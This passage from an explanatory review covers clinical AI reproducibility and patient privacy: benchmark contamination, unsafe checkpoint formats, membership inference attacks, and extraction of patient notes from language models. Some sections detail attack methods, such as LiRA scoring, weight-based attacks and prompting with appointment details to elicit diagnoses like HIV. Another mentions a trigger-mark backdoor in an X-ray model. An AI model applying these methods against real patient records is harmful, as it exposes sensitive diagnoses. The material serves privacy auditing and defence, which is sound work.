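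Clinical-T5 did so more than 15 times. Its makers removed patients who appeared in their tests from the training data, except those in MedNLI, because they reasoned that a model in real use is unlikely to meet notes it was trained on. The exception allows a rough check of whether Clinical-T5 does better mainly because it remembers test notes. In *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) compared the large Clinical-T5 model with a general model of the same size. Clinical-T5 led by 0.8 points on MedNLI (86.8% against 86.0%) and by 2.8 points on RadQA, a test of questions about radiology reports, whose patients had been removed from the training data. The two tests use different measures, but if memory of the test notes were the main advantage, the lead should have been larger on MedNLI.

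A likelier explanation is that the clinical models had learned one hospital's way of writing. Li and colleagues also tested the models on notes from another hospital system, where the clinical models did worse than the general ones. A MIMIC test can therefore overstate how well a model trained on MIMIC works elsewhere, even if none of the test notes were in its training data.

Contamination may do more harm when the training data includes the answers. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. They ran one published checkpoint on a test that mixed patients from its training data with new ones. In four comparisons, accuracy was 3 to 8 points higher on the patients from the training data.

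Zhang and colleagues treat the agreement between the four comparisons as their strongest evidence, but the comparisons overlap, so they are not independent. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. The largest comparison had only 58 items from new patients, and its gap of 3.8 points has a margin of error of more than 13 points either way.

The audit of patient splits is much more reliable because it matches identifiers exactly. In the WSI-Bench benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients were also in its own training set. The WSI-VQA benchmark kept training and test patients separate, but every hospital in its test set had also supplied training slides. A simple classifier could recognise the hospital from a slide's features with an AUROC of at least 0.95, so a model can exploit a laboratory's staining or scanner even when all the patients are new.

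Switching to MIMIC-IV, the newer version of MIMIC, does not guarantee that the test patients are new to the model either. PhysioNet notes that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012. It offers a subset of MIMIC-III that excludes patients in MIMIC-IV, which is useful for testing a model trained only on MIMIC-IV. That subset doesn't help with Bio_ClinicalBERT, which was trained on all of it. Testing Bio_ClinicalBERT requires MIMIC-IV patients who never appeared in MIMIC-III.

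If the developer has not disclosed the training data, outsiders can only look for traces of it. *EarlyDx* (2026) describes a test that gave models the first half of a radiology report's findings and asked them to continue. An open-weight model reproduced no run of ten word pieces from the real report. Two proprietary models reproduced a few such runs, up to twelve pieces long, but these could be standard radiology phrasing. *EarlyDx* points out that no such test can rule out that a model was shaped by reports whose text it cannot repeat.

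### Unsafe files and changing files

Loading a checkpoint can also be dangerous. Older PyTorch files, which often end in .bin, .pt or .pth, use a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious file can therefore copy or delete data as soon as someone opens it. On a hospital research machine, that data may include patient records.

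Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded only numbers and a short list of approved object types. Users who run older versions or turn the restriction off remain exposed. Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only a description of each array followed by its numbers. Naumann and Boag's plain-text vectors are safe for the same reason.

A safe format such as safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models also need Python code from the same download, and that code can do anything the user's account can do. The format also doesn't make the weights themselves trustworthy. Someone could retrain an X-ray model to miss pneumonia whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the image, then save it as safetensors.

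Files can also change without an attack. By default, Hugging Face's software fetches the latest version of a model, so two people who run the same script a year apart may load different weights. Specifying the version's hash, a long code that identifies one exact state of the files, avoids this. DeepInfra (2023), a company that hosts models, lists a hash for its copy of Bio_ClinicalBERT.

A hash calculated from the weights file lets users check copies from any site, because changing even one weight changes the hash. It doesn't show that the original file was safe or correct, and it can't restore a file that the owner has deleted. The paper should print the hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash beside it.

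### The minimum package

To reproduce a reported score, a reader needs at least the following.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights in a safe format, with a hash | The file runs hidden code, or is not the one the authors tested |
| Preprocessing code, with the tokenizer and exact prompts for language models | The model receives the wrong input |
| Ordered label list and thresholds | Findings swap names, or patients change category |
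| Software versions and random seeds | The code fails or gives different numbers |
| Scoring code | The same measure means two different things |
| Test records, or their identifiers for approved users to look up | The reader tests other patients |
| All training sources, including those of the starting model, and how patients were split | Contamination goes unnoticed |
| One example input with its expected output | Small errors in any of the other parts go unnoticed |

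The reporting guidelines cover much of this list. TRIPOD+AI (2024) calls for details of preprocessing, thresholds and data splits, and enough information about the model for others to make predictions with it. Item 18f covers code availability. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, adds software names and versions. It requires authors to state whether they separated the data by image, patient or institution, and whether the trained model is available. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues such guidelines, also lists TRIPOD-LLM (2025) for studies of large language models.

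TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM mainly cover what a paper should report, so a study can comply by stating that its model is unavailable. Neither has a specific item for a file hash, the order of the labels or an example with its expected output. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026) describes plans for a checklist on the code.

Sounack and colleagues examined code repositories as groundwork for TRIPOD-Code and found that only 52.1% had a README explaining the code's purpose and expected outputs, and 37.1% included data or a sample. Among the 286 repositories whose code involved random choices, 64.3% fixed the seeds. Only 3.9% of all the repositories had tests that a user could run to check whether the code still worked. A team that cannot share patient records could write such a test using an invented note or an openly licensed X-ray.

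## Can someone tell whether a patient's record was used in training?

Models usually do slightly better on the records they were trained on than on new ones. This inflates test scores when the test patients were also in the training data, and it gives outsiders a way to work out which patients' records were used in training.

Knowing that a patient's record was used in training sometimes reveals very little. If a model learned from a whole region's breast screening programme, a woman's presence in the data shows only that she went for screening. But Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point to a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Everyone in its training data has or had cancer, so being in the data reveals a cancer diagnosis. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation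 Models* (2025) points out that it can also reveal where someone received treatment.

### Two hypotheses about one record

Suppose someone has a patient's chest X-ray, which shows pneumonia, and wants to know whether a public classifier was trained on it. They run the image through the model, which gives a 95% probability of pneumonia. They can't tell from this alone whether the X-ray was in the training data, because some cases are so clear that any good model would be 95% confident without having seen them. They also need to know what probability to expect from the model with and without the X-ray in its training data.

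To fill this gap, the tester trains reference models on similar data, including the X-ray in half of the training sets. If the models with the X-ray average 95% and the models without it average 88%, a result of 95% from the model being tested suggests that the X-ray was used in training. If both groups average 95%, that result doesn't help determine whether it was used. A version that requires less computation uses only reference models without the X-ray and checks whether the tested model's result is unusually high for an X-ray that wasn't in the training data.

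Shokri and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017, calling the reference models "shadow models". Their test data included hospital discharge records from Texas, which privacy researchers still use as a benchmark called Texas-100. The attack works best on models that overfit, meaning they do much better on their training data than on new data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that clinical models are often vulnerable for this reason, since many are trained on small hospital cohorts.

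The tester therefore needs the record, its correct label and some way of getting reference models. Most strangers can't run the test because they don't have the record, and membership inference can't produce it for them.

### Scoring one record

The standard method is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). It converts each confidence $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out the values close to 100%. A confidence of 88% becomes 2.0, 95% becomes 2.9 and 99% becomes 4.6. The converted values from a group of reference models roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and a standard deviation describe them well.

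Knolle and colleagues use these figures to calculate how exposed a single record is:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidences from models that had the record in their training data, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for models that didn't. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$.

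The formula follows from the definition of the AUROC. If we pick one model of each kind at random and subtract the second score from the first, the difference also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero.

Suppose the means are 3.0 and 2.0, which correspond to confidences of about 95% and 88%, and both standard deviations are 0.5. The square root is then 0.71 and the AUROC is $\Phi(1.41)$, or about 0.92, so a tester would usually be right about this record. If the means differ by only 0.1, for example 2.1 and 2.0, the confidences are about 89% and 88%. The AUROC is then $\Phi(0.14)$, or about 0.56, which is little better than chance.

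### What an average can hide

Suppose 990 out of 1,000 patients have an AUROC of 0.51 and the other ten have 0.99. The average is 0.515. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude the model was safe to publish, although a tester could almost always tell whether those ten patients' records were used in training.

Audits usually pool all the records' scores against one model to calculate a single AUROC. The unexposed majority dominates this figure, just as it dominates an average of the patients' own AUROCs. Many researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as one in 1,000. This measure is better at detecting an exposed minority, but it doesn't show who they are or how exposed each one is. Knolle and colleagues argue that it still understates the risk to individuals.

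### An audit of seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk patient by patient in seven datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Type and stage of eye disease |
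| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Whether a condition is benign, malignant or not a growth |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 18,869 | Five groups of heart findings |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data for 100 models and not for the other 100. They calculated the AUROC for each record and assigned each patient the highest AUROC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was included.

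Taking each patient's highest score gives patients with many records higher scores, but not by enough to explain the results. With 100 models in each group, the estimated score for a record whose true score is 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.04. The patients in EMBED had more than 18 mammograms each on average, so a patient's highest score could reach about 0.57 by chance, but could not plausibly get near 1.0.

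In every dataset, the team found a small group of highly exposed patients, even though the pooled AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Overfitting does not easily explain this exposure, because the team took several precautions against it and the models' diagnostic accuracy was within a few percentage points of published results.

These scores could still miss some exposed patients. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer releases one model trained on one dataset, whereas audits usually average over many random samples of the data. A patient who stands out in one sample may be unremarkable in another. Guépin and colleagues instead kept the dataset fixed, swapped only the record being tested and varied the models' random starting weights. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 everyday photographs, the usual method missed 40% of the records that scored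 above 0.8 on theirs. For a program that generates synthetic records, trained on data about 1,000 US adults, it missed 94%. They suspect the problem is smaller in larger datasets, which would include most of the seven medical ones.

### Larger models and sharper images

The base models in the audit were small, with about 1.5 million weights, and the team shrank most images to 64 × 64 pixels to save computing time. The team also trained larger models on the skin images and CheXpert.

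On the skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model. With a larger network of the same kind, about 1 in 10,000 did, which in this dataset means one or two images. The team then tried a much larger type of model, a vision transformer already trained on 14 million ordinary images. The share of highly exposed patients rose to 1 in 1,000 with 64 × 64 images and 1 in 10 with 128 × 128 images.

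Knolle and colleagues describe this as an effect of model capacity, but the last and largest jump came from higher-resolution images, between two versions of the transformer with almost the same number of weights. The team also kept the small model's training settings for the large ones, which may have memorised more than necessary as a result. Even so, the results are a bad sign for public models, which often have more than 1.5 million weights and take more detailed images. The standard TorchXRayVision classifiers, for example, take images of 224 × 224 pixels.

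The transformers were much better at diagnosing skin conditions, so a developer would have to weigh accuracy against exposure. On CheXpert, exposure was lower overall but also grew with model size, and the transformers were worse at diagnosis than the smaller networks, so a developer would not face that trade-off.

### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues also compared the most exposed 1% of records with each dataset as a whole. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected (+126%). Black patients (+31%) and patients with cancer (+18%) were also overrepresented. Most people in these groups are still not in the top 1%. For Medicaid patients, about 2.3% of records were in it, instead of the expected 1%.

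The differences were larger among the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models had learned only to predict breast density, without tumour labels. A model can therefore expose patients because of a condition it isn't designed to detect.

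The likely reason is that these images are rare. A model can learn what an ordinary mammogram looks like from thousands of others, so leaving one out changes almost nothing. An unusual image may be one of only a few of its kind, so the model's confidence about it depends more on whether it was in the training data. Across the datasets, most of the strongly overrepresented groups each made up less than 20% of the records, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so size explains just part of the pattern. The differences by race among the mammograms are also hard to interpret because breast density varied between the groups.

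The team then trained models on the ECGs and mammograms with differential privacy, which caps each record's influence. Stricter settings reduced the exposure of all patients. But at a strict setting (ε = 1), some patients still scored above the maximum that the guarantee implies for one record. The guarantee covered each record separately, and many patients had contributed several. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a guarantee for each patient.

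### Partial and later records

A tester may not need the whole record. Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 basic items of the 64 in each emergency record, keeping ones such as age, sex, temperature, blood pressure and main complaints like chest pain. The attack became weaker overall, but some patients kept high scores. The same happened when the tester had only one of the 12 leads of an ECG. Someone who knew roughly why a person went to hospital and what the triage nurse wrote down could therefore sometimes confirm that the person was in the training data.

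A later record from the same patient may also help reveal whether the patient's older records were used in training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same group, compared predictions for patients' newer records from models trained with and without those patients' older records. The table shows how often the difference was detectable in the emergency data.

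| Type of model | Records in the training data | Later records of the same patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 93.5% | 2.25% |
| Neural network | 3.6% | 0.12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Random forests are common in clinical prediction and need far less computing power than neural networks, but here they revealed much more about whose records were used in training. In a collection of ECGs from 1.8 million patients, training on a patient's records still changed some predictions for ECGs taken more than 25 years after the last of those records. The study measured these changes but did not run a membership attack on the later ECGs. Most changes were small, so a tester with only a newer record would probably rarely succeed.

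### Does careful training prevent it?

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by attacking badly overfitted models. They tested LiRA on a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. Against a model trained as in the original LiRA paper, the attack identified 10.3% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Stronger measures against overfitting cut the share identified to 2.7%, and starting from a pretrained model as well cut it to 0.5%. These changes also raised the model's accuracy on new images from 93.6% to 97.0%.

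This seems to contradict the results on skin images, where a pretrained model exposed the most patients. Dataset size may explain some of the difference. Jebreel and colleagues trained their models on at least three times as many images as the skin models had, so each image probably had less influence on the model. The two studies also measured different things, and a low average detection rate for photographs of cars and animals is compatible with very high exposure for a few patients with unusual skin conditions.

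Jebreel and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt an attack's result for a named person. A real tester doesn't know which of the model's outputs come from records used in training, so they have to set the threshold for a positive result using reference models. That threshold often fitted the target model badly and produced more false positives than intended. The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data.

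The records an attack flags also change from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues cite a comparison of six leading attacks in which two runs of the same attack typically shared fewer than 40% of the records that either had flagged. A list of vulnerable patients from one run is therefore not much use. Knolle and colleagues' scores should be steadier, since each draws on 200 models.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) classifies any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. But someone attacking a public medical model may be able to download a reference model instead of training one.

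### A test on two public X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray classifiers from the *TorchXRayVision* library, one trained on CheXpert from Stanford and the other on MIMIC-CXR from Boston. Their only reference model was a third classifier from the library, trained on X-rays from Spain. For each X-ray, the attack measured how much more confident the target model was than the reference model, then compared the result with those for 500 other X-rays. The attack needed no extra training and ran on a computer without a graphics processor.

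The team used 25,000 X-rays from each of the two American hospitals. For the Stanford model, they treated the Stanford X-rays as members and the Boston ones as non-members, and they did the reverse for the Boston model. The AUROC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston model.

These scores mix the effect of being in the training data with differences between the hospitals, because every member came from one hospital and every non-member from the other. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes the same flaw in tests of general AI models. When members and non-members come from different sources, it is often possible to tell them apart without using the model.

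Reversing the roles rules out the possibility that Stanford X-rays are simply easier for every model. In that case, the Stanford model would have scored above 0.5 and the Boston model below it, but both scored above 0.5. However, a model trained on one hospital's X-rays will tend to be more confident about that hospital's X-rays in general, including those of patients who were never in its training data. This alone could push both scores above 0.5, even if neither model had retained anything about any individual. The Spanish reference model can't correct for this because it wasn't trained on data from either American hospital.

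In the team's main experiments on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, members and non-members came from the same hospital, and the pooled AUROC was close to 0.5. This suggests that differences between hospitals explain a good part of why the 0.61 and 0.65 were above 0.5, though the comparison isn't exact because the models in the main experiments were smaller and used coarser images.

Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue, correctly, that a real attacker would also face a mixture of sources. However, an attacker who has someone's X-ray probably knows which hospital took it. The attacker wants to know whether a particular Stanford patient was in the training data, which a test that mostly recognises Stanford X-rays doesn't show.

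A better test would compare Stanford X-rays in the training data with Stanford X-rays outside it. This should be possible because the library's makers held back part of each dataset to set their thresholds. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different control. It repeats the attack on a "blind" model trained without any of the records, and only accuracy above that baseline counts as evidence of membership. For the X-rays, the blind model would have to be trained on other patients from the same hospital, or the hospital effect would remain.

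Without such a control, nobody can say how often the attack would wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a given record. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that membership inference therefore can't prove that a developer used someone's data. The 200-model experiments don't have this weakness, because the team randomly chose which patients' records to train each model on.

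### What access to the weights adds

All of these attacks use only a model's outputs. Knolle and colleagues recognise that an attacker with the weights would be a greater threat, but set such attacks aside as unrealistic for careful deployment. That assumption is reasonable for hosted access, but not for an open release. It also doesn't fit the two public models they attacked, since TorchXRayVision automatically downloads its weights to each user's computer.

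A tester who downloads the weights can query the model without limit and can also get information that wasn't available before. The most useful is probably the gradient, which shows how much each weight would have to change for the model to fit a record better. The gradient tends to be smaller for training records, because training has already adjusted the weights to fit them.

Researchers disagree about how much having the weights helps. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible test under certain assumptions and found that it depends only on the model's error on the record. Anyone who knows the correct label can calculate that error from the outputs, so the weights would add nothing. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that those assumptions fail for stochastic gradient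 descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The best test for models trained this way also uses gradients and the curvature of the error around the final weights, and a tester needs the weights to calculate both.

The measured benefit of having the weights ranges from none to substantial. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), access to the weights raised an attack's accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on the Texas hospital records, but by 5.8 points on shopping records. In the original LiRA paper, using gradients improved the overall AUROC but didn't help at very low false-alarm rates.

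Suri and colleagues' own attack raised the AUROC on shopping records from 0.64 to 0.70. With at most 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged, it found 7.5% of members, against 1.0% for LiRA. On handwritten digits it did slightly worse than LiRA. The models were very small, and the tester had to know every other record in the training data. Few outsiders could meet that requirement, but a developer could use the method to check a model before release.

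Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, designed an attack for people who have downloaded a model and know little else about it. It relies on a mathematical result about how training ends. For some networks, the final weights $\theta$ are approximately a weighted sum of one gradient for each training record:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$$

The tester knows the weights and can calculate the gradient $g_i$ for every candidate record, so only the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are unknown. The tester then finds the coefficients that best reproduce the weights. Records with large coefficients were probably used in training.

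On a standard set of photographs, the weight-based attack found 2.8% of members while wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members, compared with 0.6% for LiRA. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. The advantage depended on the tester not knowing how the developer had trained the model. On another set of photographs, when the tester knew the training settings and had matching data, LiRA found 7.6% of members and the weight-based attack found only 3.7%. Publishing full training details, which helps others reproduce a model, also helps an attacker build accurate reference models.

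The attack works best when the tester has a set of candidate records that includes much of the training data. Approved users of MIMIC have such a set for a model trained on MIMIC, but they can already read the records. An outsider is unlikely to have such a set for a model trained on one hospital's private data.

The most direct medical evidence comes from Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*. They trained three language models on MIMIC-III notes and tried to tell passages in the training data from other passages. They measured leakage as the share of training passages flagged as training data minus the share of other passages flagged the same way. For example, flagging 54% of training passages and 47% of other passages would be a leakage of 7 percentage points.

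Attacks that used the weights consistently beat those that used only outputs, and the gradient attack was the strongest. GPT-2, which generates text, leaked the most, at about 7 points. BERT leaked less, as Lehman and Johnson would have expected. Leakage was also higher when the team combined all of a patient's passages, and patients with rarer diseases seemed to be more exposed. However, the gradient attack learned from a sample of passages already marked as in or out of the training data, which most outsiders would not have.

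Newer studies of medical models have also found weak signals on average. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports limited but measurable leakage from a model that answers questions about patient records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* found no clear separation between members and non-members in a model of structured health records, even when the tester had a long stretch of the patient's history. These averages can't rule out a few highly exposed patients, and the second study recommends testing individuals as well. That would take a lot of computation for a large model. Repeating Knolle and colleagues' experiments would take about 900 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, even though most of their models had about one-seventieth as many weights as Bio_ClinicalBERT.

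## Can patient notes, records or images be recovered from a model?

Extraction can do more harm than membership inference because it can reveal information the tester didn't know, such as a diagnosis in an old clinic note. Researchers have extracted passages of patient notes from language models and near-copies of patient scans from image generators. The amount they could extract varied widely with the type of model, its training and what the tester already knew about the patient.

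### Why generative models repeat their training data

A generative language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, it learns to predict each token of a passage from the ones before it. Training works the same way for facts about medicine and facts about one patient. Predicting "insulin" in a passage on diabetes reduces the model's error, and so does predicting a street name in a patient's social history.

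The usual measure of that error is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each real token. If the average loss is $L$, the probability of writing a typical run of $n$ tokens exactly is about

$$P \approx e^{-nL}.$$

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on family doctors' notes. Its final loss was 0.112 on the training notes and 0.447 on notes from other patients. If every token had the average loss, the model's chance of reproducing a given run of 30 tokens (about 20 words) would be 3.5% for the training notes and roughly 1 in 660,000 for the others. These figures are only a guide, because real notes mix predictable phrases with surprising ones, but they show how quickly a small difference in loss adds up over a sentence.

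Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated, and medical records contain a lot of repetition. Doctors often copy text from a patient's last note into the new one, which is known as copying forward. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average, and training went through the data three times, so a sentence copied into all 14 notes would have appeared 42 times. Of the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copying forward probably makes memorisation worse. That seems right, but the 37.5% doesn't show by how much, because they don't report how often the passages that the model didn't memorise were repeated.

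Rarity also makes a model more likely to memorise a detail, as the unusual mammograms suggested. But a detail that appears only once is used in few training steps, and models tend not to produce it unprompted. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* found that a model of structured health records generated rare codes less often than they occurred in its training data.

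Larger models memorise more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of the medical model Meditron the first 50 tokens of clinical guidelines from its training data. The version with 7 billion weights continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original text in 10.5% of cases, and the version with 70 billion did so in 21.8%. The rate was only 1.2% for Llama 2, the general model that Meditron started from.

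### Copying, paraphrase and guessing

If a patient's note contains the words "HIV positive since 2011", a model could reveal this by writing those exact words. It could also write that the patient takes daily antiretroviral tablets. That reveals the same fact, but a search for matching text would miss it. Or the model could suggest HIV because the prompt mentions symptoms that often go with it, as it would for any patient with those symptoms.

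*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* uses tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between a sound prediction and a leak. A good model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. If the model suggests it for a 36-year-old who has only high blood pressure and a sore knee, because that person's record in the training data included tuberculosis, it has leaked the record.

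A single output rarely shows whether the model is reproducing a patient's record or guessing from general patterns. The best check is to run the same prompts for similar patients who were not in the training data. If the model is equally accurate for them, it is guessing. A correct guess can still harm a patient, but leaving that patient's record out of training wouldn't have prevented it.

Exact copying can also be harmless. Li and colleagues read 400 of the passages that Meditron had reproduced from clinical guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer.

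### Early attempts on BERT

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran the first detailed tests on models like Bio_ClinicalBERT. They wanted to know whether a hospital could safely publish a model trained on notes that still contained names. They filled the name placeholders in MIMIC-III with invented names drawn from US census data and trained several BERT models on these notes. They then tried to recover each named patient's conditions from the models.

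The simplest test gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with [blank]" and measured how well each condition fitted the blank. The AUROC was 0.61 for the standard model. Ranking the conditions by how common they were in the data, without using the name, gave 0.93.

Only 0.3% of sentences in these notes contained a patient's surname, so Lehman and colleagues made the task easier by training one model only on sentences that stated a patient's name and one of their conditions. Its AUROC rose to 0.78 on a second list of conditions, but ranking conditions by frequency still reached 0.93 on that list.

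They also trained a small classifier on BERT's internal output to predict whether a patient had a given condition. It scored 0.917 when the input included the patient's name and 0.932 when it didn't. The classifier had evidently learned which conditions were common, and the names did not improve its predictions.

The results were less clear when the team made BERT generate text, which it isn't designed to do. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time. The figure was 12.2% for an ordinary BERT that had never seen the notes, and the difference could be a sign of leakage. But the figure was only 4.2% for a model whose training notes had the patient's name added to every sentence, and memorisation should have made that model the most accurate of the three. Lehman and colleagues called the results intriguing but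 inconclusive.

These tests are somewhat reassuring about Bio_ClinicalBERT, especially because its training notes had no names to link to a condition. They are weaker evidence about newer models. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models and models built to generate text might leak more, and advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data.

### What appointment details can bring out

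Ronaghi and colleagues tested the kind of model that Lehman and colleagues had warned about. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with about 80 times as many weights as Bio_ClinicalBERT, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices in 44 US states and still included names, dates and addresses.

Earlier tests often assumed that the tester had part of the patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues started with what an acquaintance might know and added information in stages. At each stage, the model wrote a note about the patient, and the team checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV.

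For each diagnosis, they compared 200 patients in the training data with 200 who weren't. About half of each group had the diagnosis. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes, although less similar in sex for HIV. The table shows the average AUROC for patients in the training data and how far it exceeded the average for the other patients.

| What the tester knew | Who might know it | Average AUROC | Excess over patients not in training |
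|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor, practice location | Billing staff, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | Someone with part of a leaked note | 0.72 | Below 0.22 |
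| The same, plus the history of the illness | Someone with more of the note | 0.71 | Below 0.22 |

With only public demographics, the model did no better than chance. Adding the patient's name and medications helped slightly, but it helped almost as much for patients the model had never seen, so most of the improvement came from general patterns. Adding appointment details helped much more, mainly for patients in the training data. The AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, 0.29 and 0.32 higher than for the comparison patients. For depression, it stayed at 0.58, little better than chance.

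When the model was prompted with appointment details, 95.9% of outputs also contained at least one run of 30 tokens that exactly matched the patient's own notes. These outputs included text from an average of 2.8 different notes, so details of one recent visit could elicit text from earlier ones.

When the tester also had the reason for the visit and the history of the illness, 85.6% of the average output was copied text, the highest share of any stage, but the model revealed slightly less about the six diagnoses. This may be because the model was reproducing the latest note more closely, and that note may not have mentioned an old diagnosis. The team also excluded patients whose extra details would have revealed the diagnosis.

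### How many patients were exposed

The AUROCs are easy to misread because they cover only the outputs that were clear about whether the patient had the diagnosis. For abortion, the outputs were clear for 76 of the 200 patients in the training data. The published figures imply that the model correctly attributed an abortion to about 58 of the roughly 100 patients with one in their records, and wrongly attributed one to a single patient. For HIV, it correctly identified 31 of roughly 90 patients and made no false attributions. The attack missed many patients, but the diagnoses it revealed were nearly always correct.

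It would be less reliable for a random patient, because about half of the test patients had each diagnosis. In the whole training group, 7.7% had a record of abortion. If the model found 57% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, the share of its attributions that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.57 \times 0.077}{0.57 \times 0.077 + 0.01 \times 0.923} \approx 0.83.$$

The 1% figure is based on one false attribution, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. The HIV result is even less certain because only 0.9% of the training patients had HIV. Finding no false attributions among about 110 patients is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. At that rate, most of the people the model described as having HIV would not have it.

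The team used GPT-5, a language model, to identify outputs that revealed a diagnosis, but it tended to wrongly include outputs that mentioned only symptoms. The team reviewed 1,084 of these classifications by hand and reversed 890. The published results include the corrections, so the main figures don't depend on GPT-5's weakest classifications.

### Limits of the appointment test

The most important limit is that the training notes were identifiable. Prompting with appointment details worked because names, dates of birth and visit dates stood at the top of each note and labelled everything that followed. The same prompt should be far less effective against a model trained on de-identified notes such as MIMIC's, but Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test one.

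The training data also included only patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, because the researchers wanted to study those whom disclosure could harm most. These diagnoses would be less common in training data drawn from all of a practice's patients.

The tests used the model after its third pass through the training notes. Its loss on new patients' notes was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, and had risen to 0.447 by the end. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new patients' notes would have released the one from the first pass. That checkpoint would probably have leaked less, although its loss on the training notes was already down to 0.192.

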